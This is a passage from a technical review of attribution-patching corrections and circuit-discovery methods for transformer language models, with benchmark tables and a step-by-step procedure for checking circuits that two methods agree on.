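In the second row, the gradient estimate is only a fifth too high, so the reliability score of 3.8 is a false alarm. Correcting the estimate with a single step gives a loss of 5.05 for a weight that can't exceed 1. Even in the last row, where nothing saturates, one step makes the estimate worse. The correction worked better in the tanh example because the curve bends the same way throughout the patch. The patches from 2 to −8 and from 1 to −1 cross the point where the sigmoid starts to bend the other way.

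### Results on five model families

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token. For IOI they swapped the names, and for year completion and factual recall they replaced the third token with a random one. Their main measure, the top-5 relative error, is the average error on the five components with the largest patching effects, divided by the range of the true effects.

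| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five correction steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 small, year completion | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |

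One correction step more than doubled the error on IOI in Pythia-410M, the only one of 14 combinations of model and task in which it made the estimate worse. The patches were too large for a second-order approximation, as in the sigmoid example with a loss of 5.05. Most attention heads were easier to estimate than the top five. The median error for heads was 4 to 7 per cent before correction and about 1 per cent after one step.

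Integrated gradients for one component at a time, the paper's accuracy baseline, should converge to the exact patching effect. But on factual recall in Gemma-2-2B, its error was still 40.6 per cent with ten gradients, almost the same as that of MS-HVP. On IOI in Pythia-410M, its error was 17.3 per cent with ten gradients and 18.5 per cent with 35. Either the response contains changes too sharp for these steps to resolve, or the reference patch changes something that the path leaves out. The paper doesn't establish which, so the similar results of the two methods are weak evidence that either is close to the exact effect on these tasks.

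The clearest success is head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small (L4H11), which detects repeated names in IOI. Real patching gives it an effect of 0.765 and ranks it 7th of 144 heads. Attribution patching gives it 0.174 and ranks it 27th, so it would narrowly be left out of a circuit of 26 heads, the size of the manual one. One correction step raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score of 1.32 was high enough to flag it, although the actual error was 3.4 times the original estimate.

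Most of the improvement in circuits comes from changes near the cut-off, like this one. Across all heads, the rank correlation with real patching barely changed (Kendall's tau went from 0.568 to 0.567), but the top 20 heads rose from 95 to 100 per cent correct.

The reliability score is better at ruling out large errors than at confirming them. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if its relative error was above 50 per cent. The AUC was 0.70. A cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the estimates, which included 89 per cent of the bad ones, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were bad. It follows that about 3 per cent of the unflagged estimates were bad, compared with 16 per cent overall. When they excluded the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the quarter with the smallest true effects, the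 AUC was above 0.97 in every model tested.

### Whether a correction costs less than a patch

Zhang and Wang recommend computing the reliability score for every component and correcting only those above a cut-off. On IOI in GPT-2, this gave 97 per cent of the improvement with a stated 28 per cent of the computation. But the reliability score contains δᵀHδ, which is also the whole one-step correction, so computing the score for a component already computes its correction. The score is more useful for deciding which components should get several correction steps or a real patch.

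Running the real patch often takes less compute than correcting the estimate. In the saturated head, five correction steps take ten backward passes and give 0.95, while one forward pass with the edge patched gives the exact answer, 0.880. Zhang and Wang point out that ten gradients for each head of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 25 GPU-days per task, which rules out running integrated gradients one head at a time. That method needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt, while patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes, which they ran to obtain their reference values.

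In October 2026, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that one HVP took as long as about 15 exact patches on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, partly because they ran the patches in batches and the HVPs one at a time. For IOI in Gemma-2-9B, correcting the scores of 256 MLP neurons in five steps took 169 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 neurons in the layer took 125 seconds.

An HVP can take much less compute per component if one product covers the whole model. Zhang and Wang describe a version that changes all the activations together and takes each component's share of the result, but it no longer corrects the effect of patching one component alone. For f = ab from the discussion of EAP-IG, where a and b both go from 1 to 0, the gradient already gives the right answer for a, −1. The function has no curvature in a alone, so the separate correction is zero. Changing both adds 0.5 from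 their interaction, and the score becomes −0.5. That is also the limit of EAP-IG, so the single-product version brings back the distortion that separate corrections avoid.

In their circuit tests on the MIB benchmark, Zhang and Wang corrected each edge separately. MS-HVP outperformed both EAP and EAP-IG on both measures of faithfulness in five of six model-task combinations. The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where EAP-IG had the higher performance score (3.29 against 2.15) and EAP came closest to the full model's behaviour.

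### GIM: estimating joint effects

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, approximates a different quantity, the effect of changing several interacting components at once. It keeps EAP's activation difference but makes three changes to the backward pass, and it needs no extra passes.

The first is to flatten the softmax. During the backward pass, GIM divides the attention logits by a temperature of 2 and computes the derivatives from the resulting weights. In the self-repair example, this changes the weights from 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 to 0.454, 0.454 and 0.092. The predicted loss from lowering one of the two main logits by 10 then rises from 0.098 to 0.42. The actual loss is 0.019 when one is lowered alone and 0.978 when both are lowered, so the new score is much too high for a single patch but close to half the joint effect. Flattening also helps with saturation. If the saturated head has only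 two positions, the estimate rises from 0.0034 to 0.18, about a fifth of the actual loss.

The second change is to freeze the denominator of layer normalisation, which removes the compensation from rescaling.

The third corrects double counting in products. Suppose a query is 4x and a key is 5x, with x = 3, so their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting x to zero removes 180. Multiplying the gradient by x gives 360, because the gradient counts the effect once through the query and again through the key. GIM therefore halves the gradient wherever two such quantities multiply: queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two branches of a gated MLP. But an edge into the query alone changes only one factor, so the ordinary gradient of the product is exact and halving it gives half the true effect. Edin and colleagues accept that always halving the gradient is too coarse when a component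 contributes more to one factor than to the other.

The changes were removed one at a time to see which ones matter. This was tested on finding which input tokens determine a model's answer, which takes less compute than finding circuits. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the output as the highest-scoring tokens are removed. The values below are averages over five models and six datasets.

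| Version of GIM | Average comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.67 |
| Without flattening the softmax | 0.66 |
| Without freezing layer normalisation | 0.55 |
| Without halving products | 0.36 |

Halving the products mattered most. The softmax change, which targets self-repair, had little effect on this measure and a small benefit on a companion measure that removes the lowest-scoring tokens first. It could matter more for circuits, where edges into queries and keys have their own scores, but the experiment doesn't test that. Freezing layer normalisation didn't always help, since removing the freeze in the larger Qwen model raised or matched comprehensiveness on all six datasets.

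GIM's circuits did well on one measure, MIB's performance score, which is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for EAP. Its circuits also scored higher than those built by actually patching every edge in two of the three cases where both results exist. On multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model, GIM scored 2.47, compared with 0.85 for actual patching.

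No method can estimate patching effects better than real patching, so this benchmark must reward something else. It gives higher scores to circuits that outperform the full model, which a circuit can do by leaving out components that work against the right answer. On MIB's other measure, which penalises any departure from the full model's performance, GIM scored about the same as EAP-IG. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones.

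### RelP: different rules for the backward pass

RelP takes its backward signal from layer-wise relevance propagation, which has a separate rule for each type of layer. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues froze the denominator of layer normalisation, left linear layers unchanged, and halved the gradient at gated MLPs. They used no special rule for attention, so RelP treats the softmax as EAP does.

The remaining rule concerns the MLP's activation function. GPT-2 uses GELU, which multiplies its input x by a number Φ(x) that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, so it approximates the curve with a straight line from zero through the current point, whereas the gradient uses the tangent at that point. If a patch moves x from −1 to 2, the output rises by 2.11. The curve slopes slightly downwards at −1, so the gradient predicts a fall of 0.25. RelP predicts a rise of 0.48, which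 is far too small but has the right sign. RelP is exact when a patch moves x to zero.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared scores with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models and found a large improvement on MLP outputs.

| Model | MLP outputs, attribution patching | MLP outputs, RelP | Attention outputs, attribution patching | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
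| GPT-2 large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 |

These are Pearson correlations, so a few very large effects can dominate them. In GPT-2 small, a method that corrected only the score of the problematic first MLP could raise the correlation a lot without improving most other scores. The scores are also for whole component outputs, not edges. The gain was much smaller in Qwen2-7B, the largest model, and results for GPT-2 small's attention outputs got slightly worse.

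Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't remove the rules one at a time, so their results don't show how much each contributed. We can't infer this from GIM's ablation either, because on GPT-2, which has no gated MLPs, GIM and their method share only the frozen denominator.

### Learning the errors from a few exact patches

GUIDED-AP, which Zhang, Zheng and Wang published in October 2026, leaves the gradient alone and learns its errors from a sample. For a single prompt, it works as follows:

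1. Score every component by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components into eight equal groups by the size of their scores, draw 64 at random in equal numbers from the groups, and patch them.
3. Take the median of the 64 errors and add it to the score of every component that remains unpatched.
4. Patch another 192 components, those with the largest scores, and use the exact results.

The median matters because a few errors are much larger than the rest. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.50, their median is 0.03 but their mean is 0.124, and correcting by the mean would make most of the estimates worse.

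The natural alternative is to spend the same time patching only the components with the largest scores. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP's average error was 17 per cent lower than this alternative's on IOI, 20 per cent lower on subject–verb agreement and 26 per cent lower on factual recall. The random sample was essential, because applying the median error of the highest-scoring components to the rest increased the error in eight of nine settings. The errors measured at the top of a shortlist may therefore not be similar to those of edges further down.

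This correction does little to improve a circuit, because adding the same number to every unpatched score leaves their signed order unchanged. Both approaches already recovered nearly all of the ten largest effects.

A second version learns a separate correction for each component from earlier prompts and applies it to the component's average score over new prompts, which could change the ranking. This relies on errors recurring across prompts. Across six combinations of model and task, the correlation between a head's errors on two halves of the calibration prompts was between 0.57 and 0.81. On factual recall in two Qwen models, corrections learned from 1,600 exact patches on 50 prompts reduced the error of the average scores by 75 to 79 per cent, with no patching of the new prompts.

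The same procedure raised the error by 52 per cent on IOI in one of the two models. A learned correction helps only if it has the same sign as the real average error and is less than twice its size. The calibration step patched heads on the prompts where their scores were largest, and errors on those prompts may not be typical. It isn't clear that the correction helped on subject–verb agreement, and it didn't clearly help find the ten largest average effects on any task. Where the correction did help, it had to be used on roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts before it saved as much computation as the initial patching took.

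### Local repairs and downstream error

Zhang and Wang object to local repairs, such as AtP*'s exact softmax, because a neuron's output passes through residual additions, normalisation and the final conversion to logits, which are linear or nearly so. The curvature of the neuron's own activation function is therefore a poor predictor of the metric's curvature, which depends on whichever later non-linearity the patch disturbs. When they corrected neurons using only the local curvature, the error exceeded 750 per cent.

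That is a strong result for MLP neurons, but it doesn't extend to edges into queries and keys, where the softmax alone can reduce the gradient to almost zero. In the saturated example, the local repair is exact, while one step of the network-wide correction removes almost none of the error.

Zhang and Wang's main comparison does not include AtP*, but they tested their own reimplementation of it in an appendix, with 20 prompts on Pythia-410M.

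| Method | Error on attention heads | Error on MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 4.4% | 35.2% |
| AtP*, as reimplemented | 2.9% | 33.8% |
| GIM | 2.6% | 31.4% |
| One HVP correction step | 1.0% | 11.7% |

The neuron results fit their argument, but the head results don't test the softmax repair. They patched head outputs, which come after each head's own softmax, so AtP*'s exact calculation for queries and keys had nothing to correct. Their reimplementation also differs from the method Kramár and colleagues described. It linearises the softmax in the backward pass instead of recomputing it, and its version of GradDrop selects components by how their activations change instead of dropping each layer in turn. None of these papers reports a fair test, which would patch edges into queries and keys and compare the exact softmax, the network-wide correction and a combination of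 the two.

GIM beat attribution patching in this small test, but in the main comparison its top-5 error was significantly worse on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2, its error was 54.7 per cent, against 18.1 per cent for attribution patching. Halving the gradient at every product changes the scale of the scores, which could explain part of the difference. But GIM also ranked heads less accurately, finding 74.8 per cent of the five most important heads, against 87.6 per cent for attribution patching. GIM estimates joint effects, so its scores should differ from the effects of single patches wherever components interact. This is consistent with GIM finding good circuits on MIB while estimating the effects of single heads poorly.

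### Choosing a correction

| Aim | Most suitable method | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effects for a short list of edges | Real patching | Needs one forward pass per edge |
| Ranking many edges into queries and keys | Recomputing the softmax | Leaves downstream error |
| Ranking MLP outputs across a model | RelP | Little tested on large models |
| A circuit that performs the task well | GIM | Scores don't estimate single patches |
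| Average effects over thousands of similar prompts | GUIDED-AP's learned corrections | Can make the error worse on some tasks |
| Finding estimates that need a real patch | Reliability score | Many false alarms |

Correcting both methods in a comparison doesn't necessarily make them more independent. MS-HVP and integrated gradients applied to one component at a time both estimate the patching effect. As their linearisation errors shrink, they agree more because both estimates are more accurate. But they also come closer to sharing the failures of single-edge patching, such as missing the importance of inputs that can replace each other.

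GIM and RelP modify the gradient in overlapping ways. Both freeze the denominator of layer normalisation, so they share an error on patches that change the length of the residual stream. In models with gated MLPs, they also halve the gradient through the same products. Both keep EAP's activation difference, so they miss edges that carry the same value on both prompts. Correcting two methods with the same set of exact patches also links their errors, because an unrepresentative sample would shift both sets of scores in the same direction.

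A pair such as EAP-IG and RelP differs more. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that their circuits of individual MLP neurons had an overlap of only 0.16, even lower than for whole components, and that a larger share of EAP-IG's components came from early layers. If both methods keep an edge, it is less likely to be there because of an error specific to one method's backward pass. However, both may still miss an important edge when attention is saturated, since RelP propagates its signal back through the same flat softmax. For edges into queries and keys, pairing either method with the exact softmax calculation removes more of the shared error than pairing them with each other.

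## Checking an agreed circuit when no manual analysis exists

When two methods return nearly the same circuit, patching every edge would show how far to trust them. Researchers have done this in GPT-2 small, but in larger models it soon costs too much. A much smaller number of patches can still test the agreement if they go to the edges where shared errors are most likely:

1. Run at least two methods with different sources of error, each on the full graph. A method that searches only the edges another method has kept can't find that method's false negatives.
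2. Cut both circuits to the same size and sort the edges into those that both keep, those that both reject and those in dispute. Each group can contain a different kind of mistake.
3. Patch every kept and disputed edge, plus a random sample of the rejected ones. The kept edges may include shared false positives, and only the sample gives direct evidence of shared false negatives.
4. Sample more heavily from rejected edges where gradients are least trustworthy. Important edges are too rare in this group for a purely random sample to find many.
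5. Patch rejected edges in groups, because edges that can replace one another have no effect when patched singly.
6. Repeat with another corruption, metric and patching direction, changing one at a time. Both methods depend on these choices, so comparing the methods can't test them.
7. Run the circuit on prompts that neither method has used. Accurate scores for single edges don't guarantee that the edges work together.

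### Choosing methods and sorting the edges

The library by Seth and colleagues is convenient for the first step because its six best-tested algorithms rely on different approximations. EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP use gradients, and ACDC uses search. IBCircuit trains a mask that preserves the behaviour with as little of the model as possible. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks both through the model. IBCircuit and CD-T do not need a corrupted prompt, but this library's versions score nodes, not edges, so they can only indicate which nodes' edges to patch.

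On IOI in GPT-2 small, the three gradient methods all had patching scores of 1.00, meaning their circuits recovered the full behaviour when all other components had corrupted values. CD-T scored 0.89, but twelve of its top fifteen components were MLPs and none were heads from the manual circuit. A third gradient method therefore adds little to the comparison, while CD-T's result raises a question that patching can answer.

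Suppose two methods each return 500 edges of GPT-2 small and agree on 400 of them. They then disagree on 200 edges and both reject the other 31,891. Patching the 600 edges that at least one method kept, plus 300 that both rejected, takes 900 runs per batch of prompts, less than 3 per cent of the runs needed to patch every edge. It's best to decide beforehand how large an effect counts as important, so that the results can't influence the threshold.

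The edges on which the two methods disagree also help show where to sample. If EAP-IG kept several important edges into saturated heads and EAP missed them, the edges that both methods reject may include more severe cases of the same error.

### What a random sample can rule out

If a share q of the rejected edges matters, the chance that n randomly chosen edges include none of them is about (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest share that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence:

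q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If all 300 sampled edges prove unimportant, up to 1 per cent of the rejected edges may still matter. In this example that is 315 edges, almost as many as the 400 that both methods keep. If a sample of 1,000 contains no important edges, the limit falls to 93, and with a sample of 3,000 it falls to 30. Lowering it to 10 requires patching about 7,600 edges, nearly a quarter of those rejected.

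If two of the 300 sampled edges matter, the best estimate is that the methods have missed about 210 edges, and the upper limit is about 660, or just over 2 per cent.

### Sampling where gradients fail

EAP already computes the activations and gradients needed to check for two of the warning signs. One is a large difference between the exact change in attention and the change the gradient predicts. The other is cancellation between positions, between prompts, or between the paths out of a node.

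The reliability score divides the curvature term by the gradient estimate. Both methods reject an edge because this estimate is small, so an edge with almost no effect can get a high score. For estimates near zero, Zhang and Wang recommend looking at the absolute error instead, which here means ranking edges by the size of the curvature term alone. Computing this term for one edge usually takes more work than patching the edge. It takes less computation to calculate the term once for each of the 157 nodes that send output, then sample more edges from the nodes with the largest values.

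Suppose these signs flag 2,000 of the 31,891 rejected edges. If a random sample of 300 flagged edges contains none that matter, then probably at most 18 of the 2,000 do. This estimate doesn't apply to the other 29,891 edges. Even if a random sample of 300 from those also contained none that matter, 295 of them could still matter.

Suppose that 40 of the flagged edges matter and no other rejected edges do. A sample of 300 flagged edges would contain about six that matter, while a sample of 300 from the whole rejected group would contain none about 69 per cent of the time.

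The flagged and unflagged samples need separate estimates. If 6 of 300 sampled flagged edges are important, there are about 40 misses among all 2,000 flagged edges. Pooling that sample with 300 unflagged edges, none of them important, would give a rate of 1 per cent, which would wrongly imply more than 300 misses across the whole group.

### Bounding the largest missed effect

A sample limits how many important edges remain, but not how large their effects are. To limit the size, Kramár and colleagues developed a diagnostic for AtP* that patches many nodes at once:

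1. Set aside the nodes with the highest AtP* scores, 1,024 in their tests.
2. Form a random subset of the rest by including each node with a small probability p, such as 0.01.
3. Patch the whole subset in one run and record the effect.
4. Repeat this many times with new subsets.
5. For each node, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets with it. The difference estimates the node's own effect.

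A one-sided Welch's t-test, which compares two averages whose variances may differ, then checks whether the data rule out an effect of size θ or more:

t = (θ − |ī₊ − ī₋|) / √(s₊²/n₊ + s₋²/n₋)

Here ī, s and n are the average effect, the standard deviation and the number of runs, with + for subsets that include the node and − for those that don't. The null hypothesis is that there is a large missed effect, whereas in a significance test it is usually that there is no effect. The upper bound is the smallest θ that the test can exclude for every remaining node.

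The estimate relies on near-additivity: the effect of patching a subset must be close to the sum of its members' separate effects. If pairs of nodes interact, and σ is the extra effect of patching a given pair together, the expected estimate for node i is

effect of i + p · (sum of σ over all pairs that include i)

The small p keeps this bias low, but it means the diagnostic can detect almost no redundancy. If patching two interchangeable nodes together lowers the metric by 1, the estimate for each at p = 0.01 is −0.01, so the bound could be far below the pair's joint effect. The test also assumes the subset effects are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues suggest a bootstrap test as a more reliable alternative, though it takes more resources.

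The AtP* paper tested the diagnostic on Pythia-12B at confidence levels of 90, 99 and 99.9 per cent. Where AtP* had missed a large effect, the diagnostic's upper bound on missed effects settled near the true size of that effect fairly early. On a set of many prompt pairs where AtP* had missed no large effect, the bound kept falling with more samples. For such sets, the diagnostic took far less computation than patching the top 1,024 nodes on every pair.

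Subset sampling was tested on nodes, but one can patch random subsets of edges in the same way. With p = 0.01, a subset of the 31,891 rejected edges contains about 319, and 3,000 runs include each edge about 30 times. If the subset effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, each edge's estimate has a standard error of about 0.018. Among so many edges, chance alone will put at least one estimate about four standard errors from zero. The bound on an edge's effect is therefore unlikely to fall much below six standard errors, or 0.11 logits, even if no edge matters. That is 3 per cent of GPT-2 small's average logit difference on IOI. Halving the bound requires four times as many runs.

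### How rare the misses were in Pythia

Kramár and colleagues also measured how many forward passes it takes to find the K nodes with the largest true effects. They patched nodes in order of estimated effect until they had found all K, and included the passes needed for the estimates in the count. They call this total the cost of verified recall. A perfect ranking would need K patches.

One badly ranked node can account for most of the patches needed to find every important node. If 99 of the 100 most important nodes are among the first 120 in the ranking and the last is in position 5,000, finding all 100 takes 5,000 patches, while finding 90 takes at most 120. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with a target of 90 per cent. For Pythia-12B, on one factual-recall prompt pair and one IOI pair, the results indicated that AtP*'s false negatives were a small minority of the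 important nodes. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of ordinary text, so its success didn't depend entirely on carefully matched prompts.

The recall results are encouraging for anyone who needs a shortlist, but less so for anyone who needs a circuit, because a circuit can fail if one edge is missing, as EAP's circuit did on subject–verb agreement. The results also concern single nodes, so they don't show how often two edge methods miss the same edge.

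### Patching groups of rejected edges

To speed up their search, Kramár and colleagues also tried dividing nodes into fixed blocks, patching each block as a unit, and then testing the individual nodes in the blocks with the largest effects. A block that has a large effect, but whose nodes have almost none when patched individually, is a sign of redundancy.

In Zhang and Wang's second-order analysis, patching components i and j together adds an interaction of δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ to their separate effects. The rejected edges in the example form about 508 million pairs, so testing each pair is impractical. Testing random blocks of edges doesn't help much either, because with 250 edges to a block, two interchangeable edges share a block less than 1 per cent of the time. Edges into the same query, key or value, or from heads with similar attention patterns, are better candidates for a block.

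When patching a block of edges has a large effect, restoring one edge at a time while the rest stay patched is a better way to find the edges responsible than testing each half of the block. Restoring either of two interchangeable edges brings the behaviour back, which identifies both. Testing halves misses them if the split separates them, because patching either half alone then has no effect.

These tests still miss a redundant edge when its partner is in the circuit, which can happen with ACDC. A kept edge that has no effect when patched alone is a sign of this. Leaving that edge patched while testing groups of rejected edges can reveal its replacement.

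### Changing the corruption, metric and direction

The corrupted prompt determines what the circuit has to explain. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of replacing a name in an IOI prompt with a random one. The task then becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name, which differs from producing the indirect object. If an edge matters with one corruption but not another, one circuit may be missing it, or the two corruptions may define different tasks. Comparing what each corruption holds constant usually shows which explanation applies.

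The choice of metric may matter less for accuracy. Kramár and colleagues tried three metrics on IOI in Pythia-12B and found no sign that AtP*'s accuracy depended much on the choice. But logit difference depends on which wrong answer is used for comparison, and that choice may be arbitrary when several continuations are plausible. Kramár and colleagues also saw nodes that had a strong effect only for a particular name, which averaging over prompts hides.

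Reversing the patching direction, from noising to denoising, mainly helps find redundant edges. Another check is to change the values that replace activations outside the circuit. In tests by Seth and colleagues, the node circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and EAP-GP recovered the full behaviour on IOI when components outside the circuit had corrupted values. With zeros instead, the circuits scored 0.88, 0.70 and 0.22. Zeros can push a model into states it never normally enters, so EAP-GP's low score doesn't prove that its circuit is wrong. The results do show that circuits with equal scores can still differ greatly.

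### Calibrating on models with known circuits

The same two methods can also be run on models built to contain a known circuit. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers for this purpose. Most are based on models made with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformers. The weights of compiled models are mostly zero, so gradients and patches may behave differently in them than in ordinary models. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to follow the same programs. During training, they patched components that should perform a step of the program and penalised the model unless its output changed as the program's output would. They also patched components outside the circuit and penalised any change in the output.

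They compared discovery methods on their 16 main models, measuring how well each method ranked the true edges above the rest. ACDC and EAP-IG were statistically indistinguishable, while plain EAP did poorly. The models had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until they passed every intervention test. These small gradients could explain EAP's poor performance, and if they do, results on these models overstate the error that EAP would make in an ordinary network.

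A useful check on agreement compares the number of true edges both methods miss with the number expected if their errors were independent. Comparing each method separately with the known circuit can't show how many misses they share.

Known circuits have limits too. Each InterpBench model performs only one task, and most have no more than four heads per layer. Setting the activations of some components outside the supposed circuit to zero also changes the output. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits aren't entirely correct, though they note that zeroing activations is widely considered unreliable.

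Measurements on GPT-2 small show why a manual circuit isn't a safe substitute. On 10,000 IOI prompts, some nodes outside the manual circuit had larger effects than some inside it. Patching the first MLP, which the manual analysis hadn't studied, changed the answer on 99.9 per cent of prompts.

### What MIB can settle

MIB compares methods by how well their circuits preserve a model's behaviour. Its CMD measure is the average distance between a circuit's faithfulness and the full model's value of 1, over circuit sizes from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the edges, so 0 is best. MIB also includes one model with a known IOI circuit and reports an AUC for it.

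| Method | AUC, known circuit (higher is better) | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, IOI in Qwen2.5-0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Real patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations layer by layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

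In GPT-2 small, all four discovery methods are almost equally good, so their CMD scores don't identify the edges they get wrong. In the Qwen model, real patching does much worse than either version of EAP-IG, although it measures each edge's effect exactly. On the known circuit, it does worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for real patching because it is slow, and they point out that it tests each edge independently of the others.

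Real patching can therefore determine whether a gradient estimate of an edge's effect is wrong, but not whether the edge belongs in the circuit. For that reason, the procedure also includes group patches and a test of the whole circuit.

MIB is good evidence about which methods tend to produce faithful circuits. Its private test set uses names and objects that don't appear in the public IOI data, which makes it harder to tune a method to the benchmark. But the benchmark can't confirm a circuit for a new task. It also doesn't penalise methods for what they miss because of the choice of corruption, since it uses the same type of corrupted prompt for discovery and evaluation. Methods that used those prompts for discovery did better than methods that used average activations, partly because their discovery setting matched the evaluation.

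*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on MIB, reports that combining methods and discarding components with unstable contributions worked particularly well. Combining methods averages out the errors specific to each but preserves any they share. The same methods also can't be used to check the resulting circuit independently.

### Held-out prompts and the model's errors

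Even on new prompts, a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a baseline. Seth and colleagues compared EAP-IG circuits with random circuits of the same size on IOI. In Llama-3.2-1B, the EAP-IG circuit scored 7.2 times as high as the random circuits on the task metric. In Gemma-2-2B the ratio was only 1.2, although the EAP-IG circuit recovered the full behaviour in both models.

A high average can also hide failures on prompts that the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (September 2026) measured how often each circuit's answer matches the model's, separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong. For IOI in GPT-2 small, they replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations.

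| Circuit | Size | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The manual circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956, but it chose the correct name on most of the prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong. The model chose the wrong name on only 0.9 per cent of these prompts, so a circuit that always chose the correct name would agree with the model on 99.1 per cent of them. All three automatic methods selected circuits to match the model's whole output distribution, including its mistakes.

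The rarity of errors during discovery only partly explains why circuits reproduce them less often than correct answers. When Zhang, Geng and colleagues gave errors half the total weight in ACDC, agreement on errors rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. On hard science questions in Gemma-2-2B, 38 per cent of the discovery examples were errors, but a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of the correct answers and only 54.4 per cent of the wrong ones.

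The manual circuit failed to reproduce some of the model's errors because it left out specific heads. Adding back 63 combinations of head and token position raised agreement on errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent in a separate test, and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.4 percentage points. Random additions with the same structure reached at most 41.3 per cent agreement on errors. Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence. Replacing it with the information they would have carried for the word "snack" produced the correct name on 107 of the 137 prompts where the larger circuit had reproduced an error that the manual circuit had missed.

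The gap did not appear for an EAP-IG circuit on the documentation-string task, which reproduced 69.4 per cent of errors and 65.6 per cent of correct answers. Models also tend to make errors when two answers have similar logits, so a small inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. Comparing correct and incorrect answers with equally close logits narrowed several, but not all, of the gaps on the science questions, and gaps remained for every IOI circuit.

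The last step of the procedure should therefore report agreement on correct and incorrect answers separately, and count an error as reproduced only if the circuit gives the same wrong answer. This can take many prompts, because at an error rate of 0.9 per cent, 1,000 held-out prompts contain about nine errors, too few for a useful estimate.

### Reading the results

| Pattern of results | What the agreement probably reflects | What to do next |
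|---|---|---|
| Kept edges have large effects, sampled and grouped rejected edges don't, and the circuit works on held-out prompts | Accuracy | Report the sampling bound with the circuit |
| Rejected edges have large effects when patched singly, mostly at saturated heads, cancelling paths or large early patches | Shared linearisation error, with false negatives | Patch all similar edges, or rescore them with a local repair |
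| Kept edges have little effect, whether patched singly, in groups or by denoising | Shared linearisation error, with scores that are too high | Remove them and test the circuit again |
| Kept edges have no effect singly but a large effect together with rejected ones | Shared blind spot for redundancy if both methods left out the replacements | Add the replacements and test the larger circuit |
| Rejected edges have no effect singly but a large effect as a group | Shared blind spot, from testing edges one at a time | Restore them one by one to find the interchangeable edges |
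| Rejected edges matter only with another corruption or metric | Shared blind spot, unless the change has altered the task | Check what the original prompts and metric held constant |
| The circuit reproduces correct answers but not errors | Shared blind spot for influences that matter when the model is wrong | Compare prompts with equally close logits, then search for components that restore the errors |
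| Samples and groups reveal nothing, but the circuit fails on held-out prompts | Undecided | Enlarge the sample and repeat discovery on more varied prompts |
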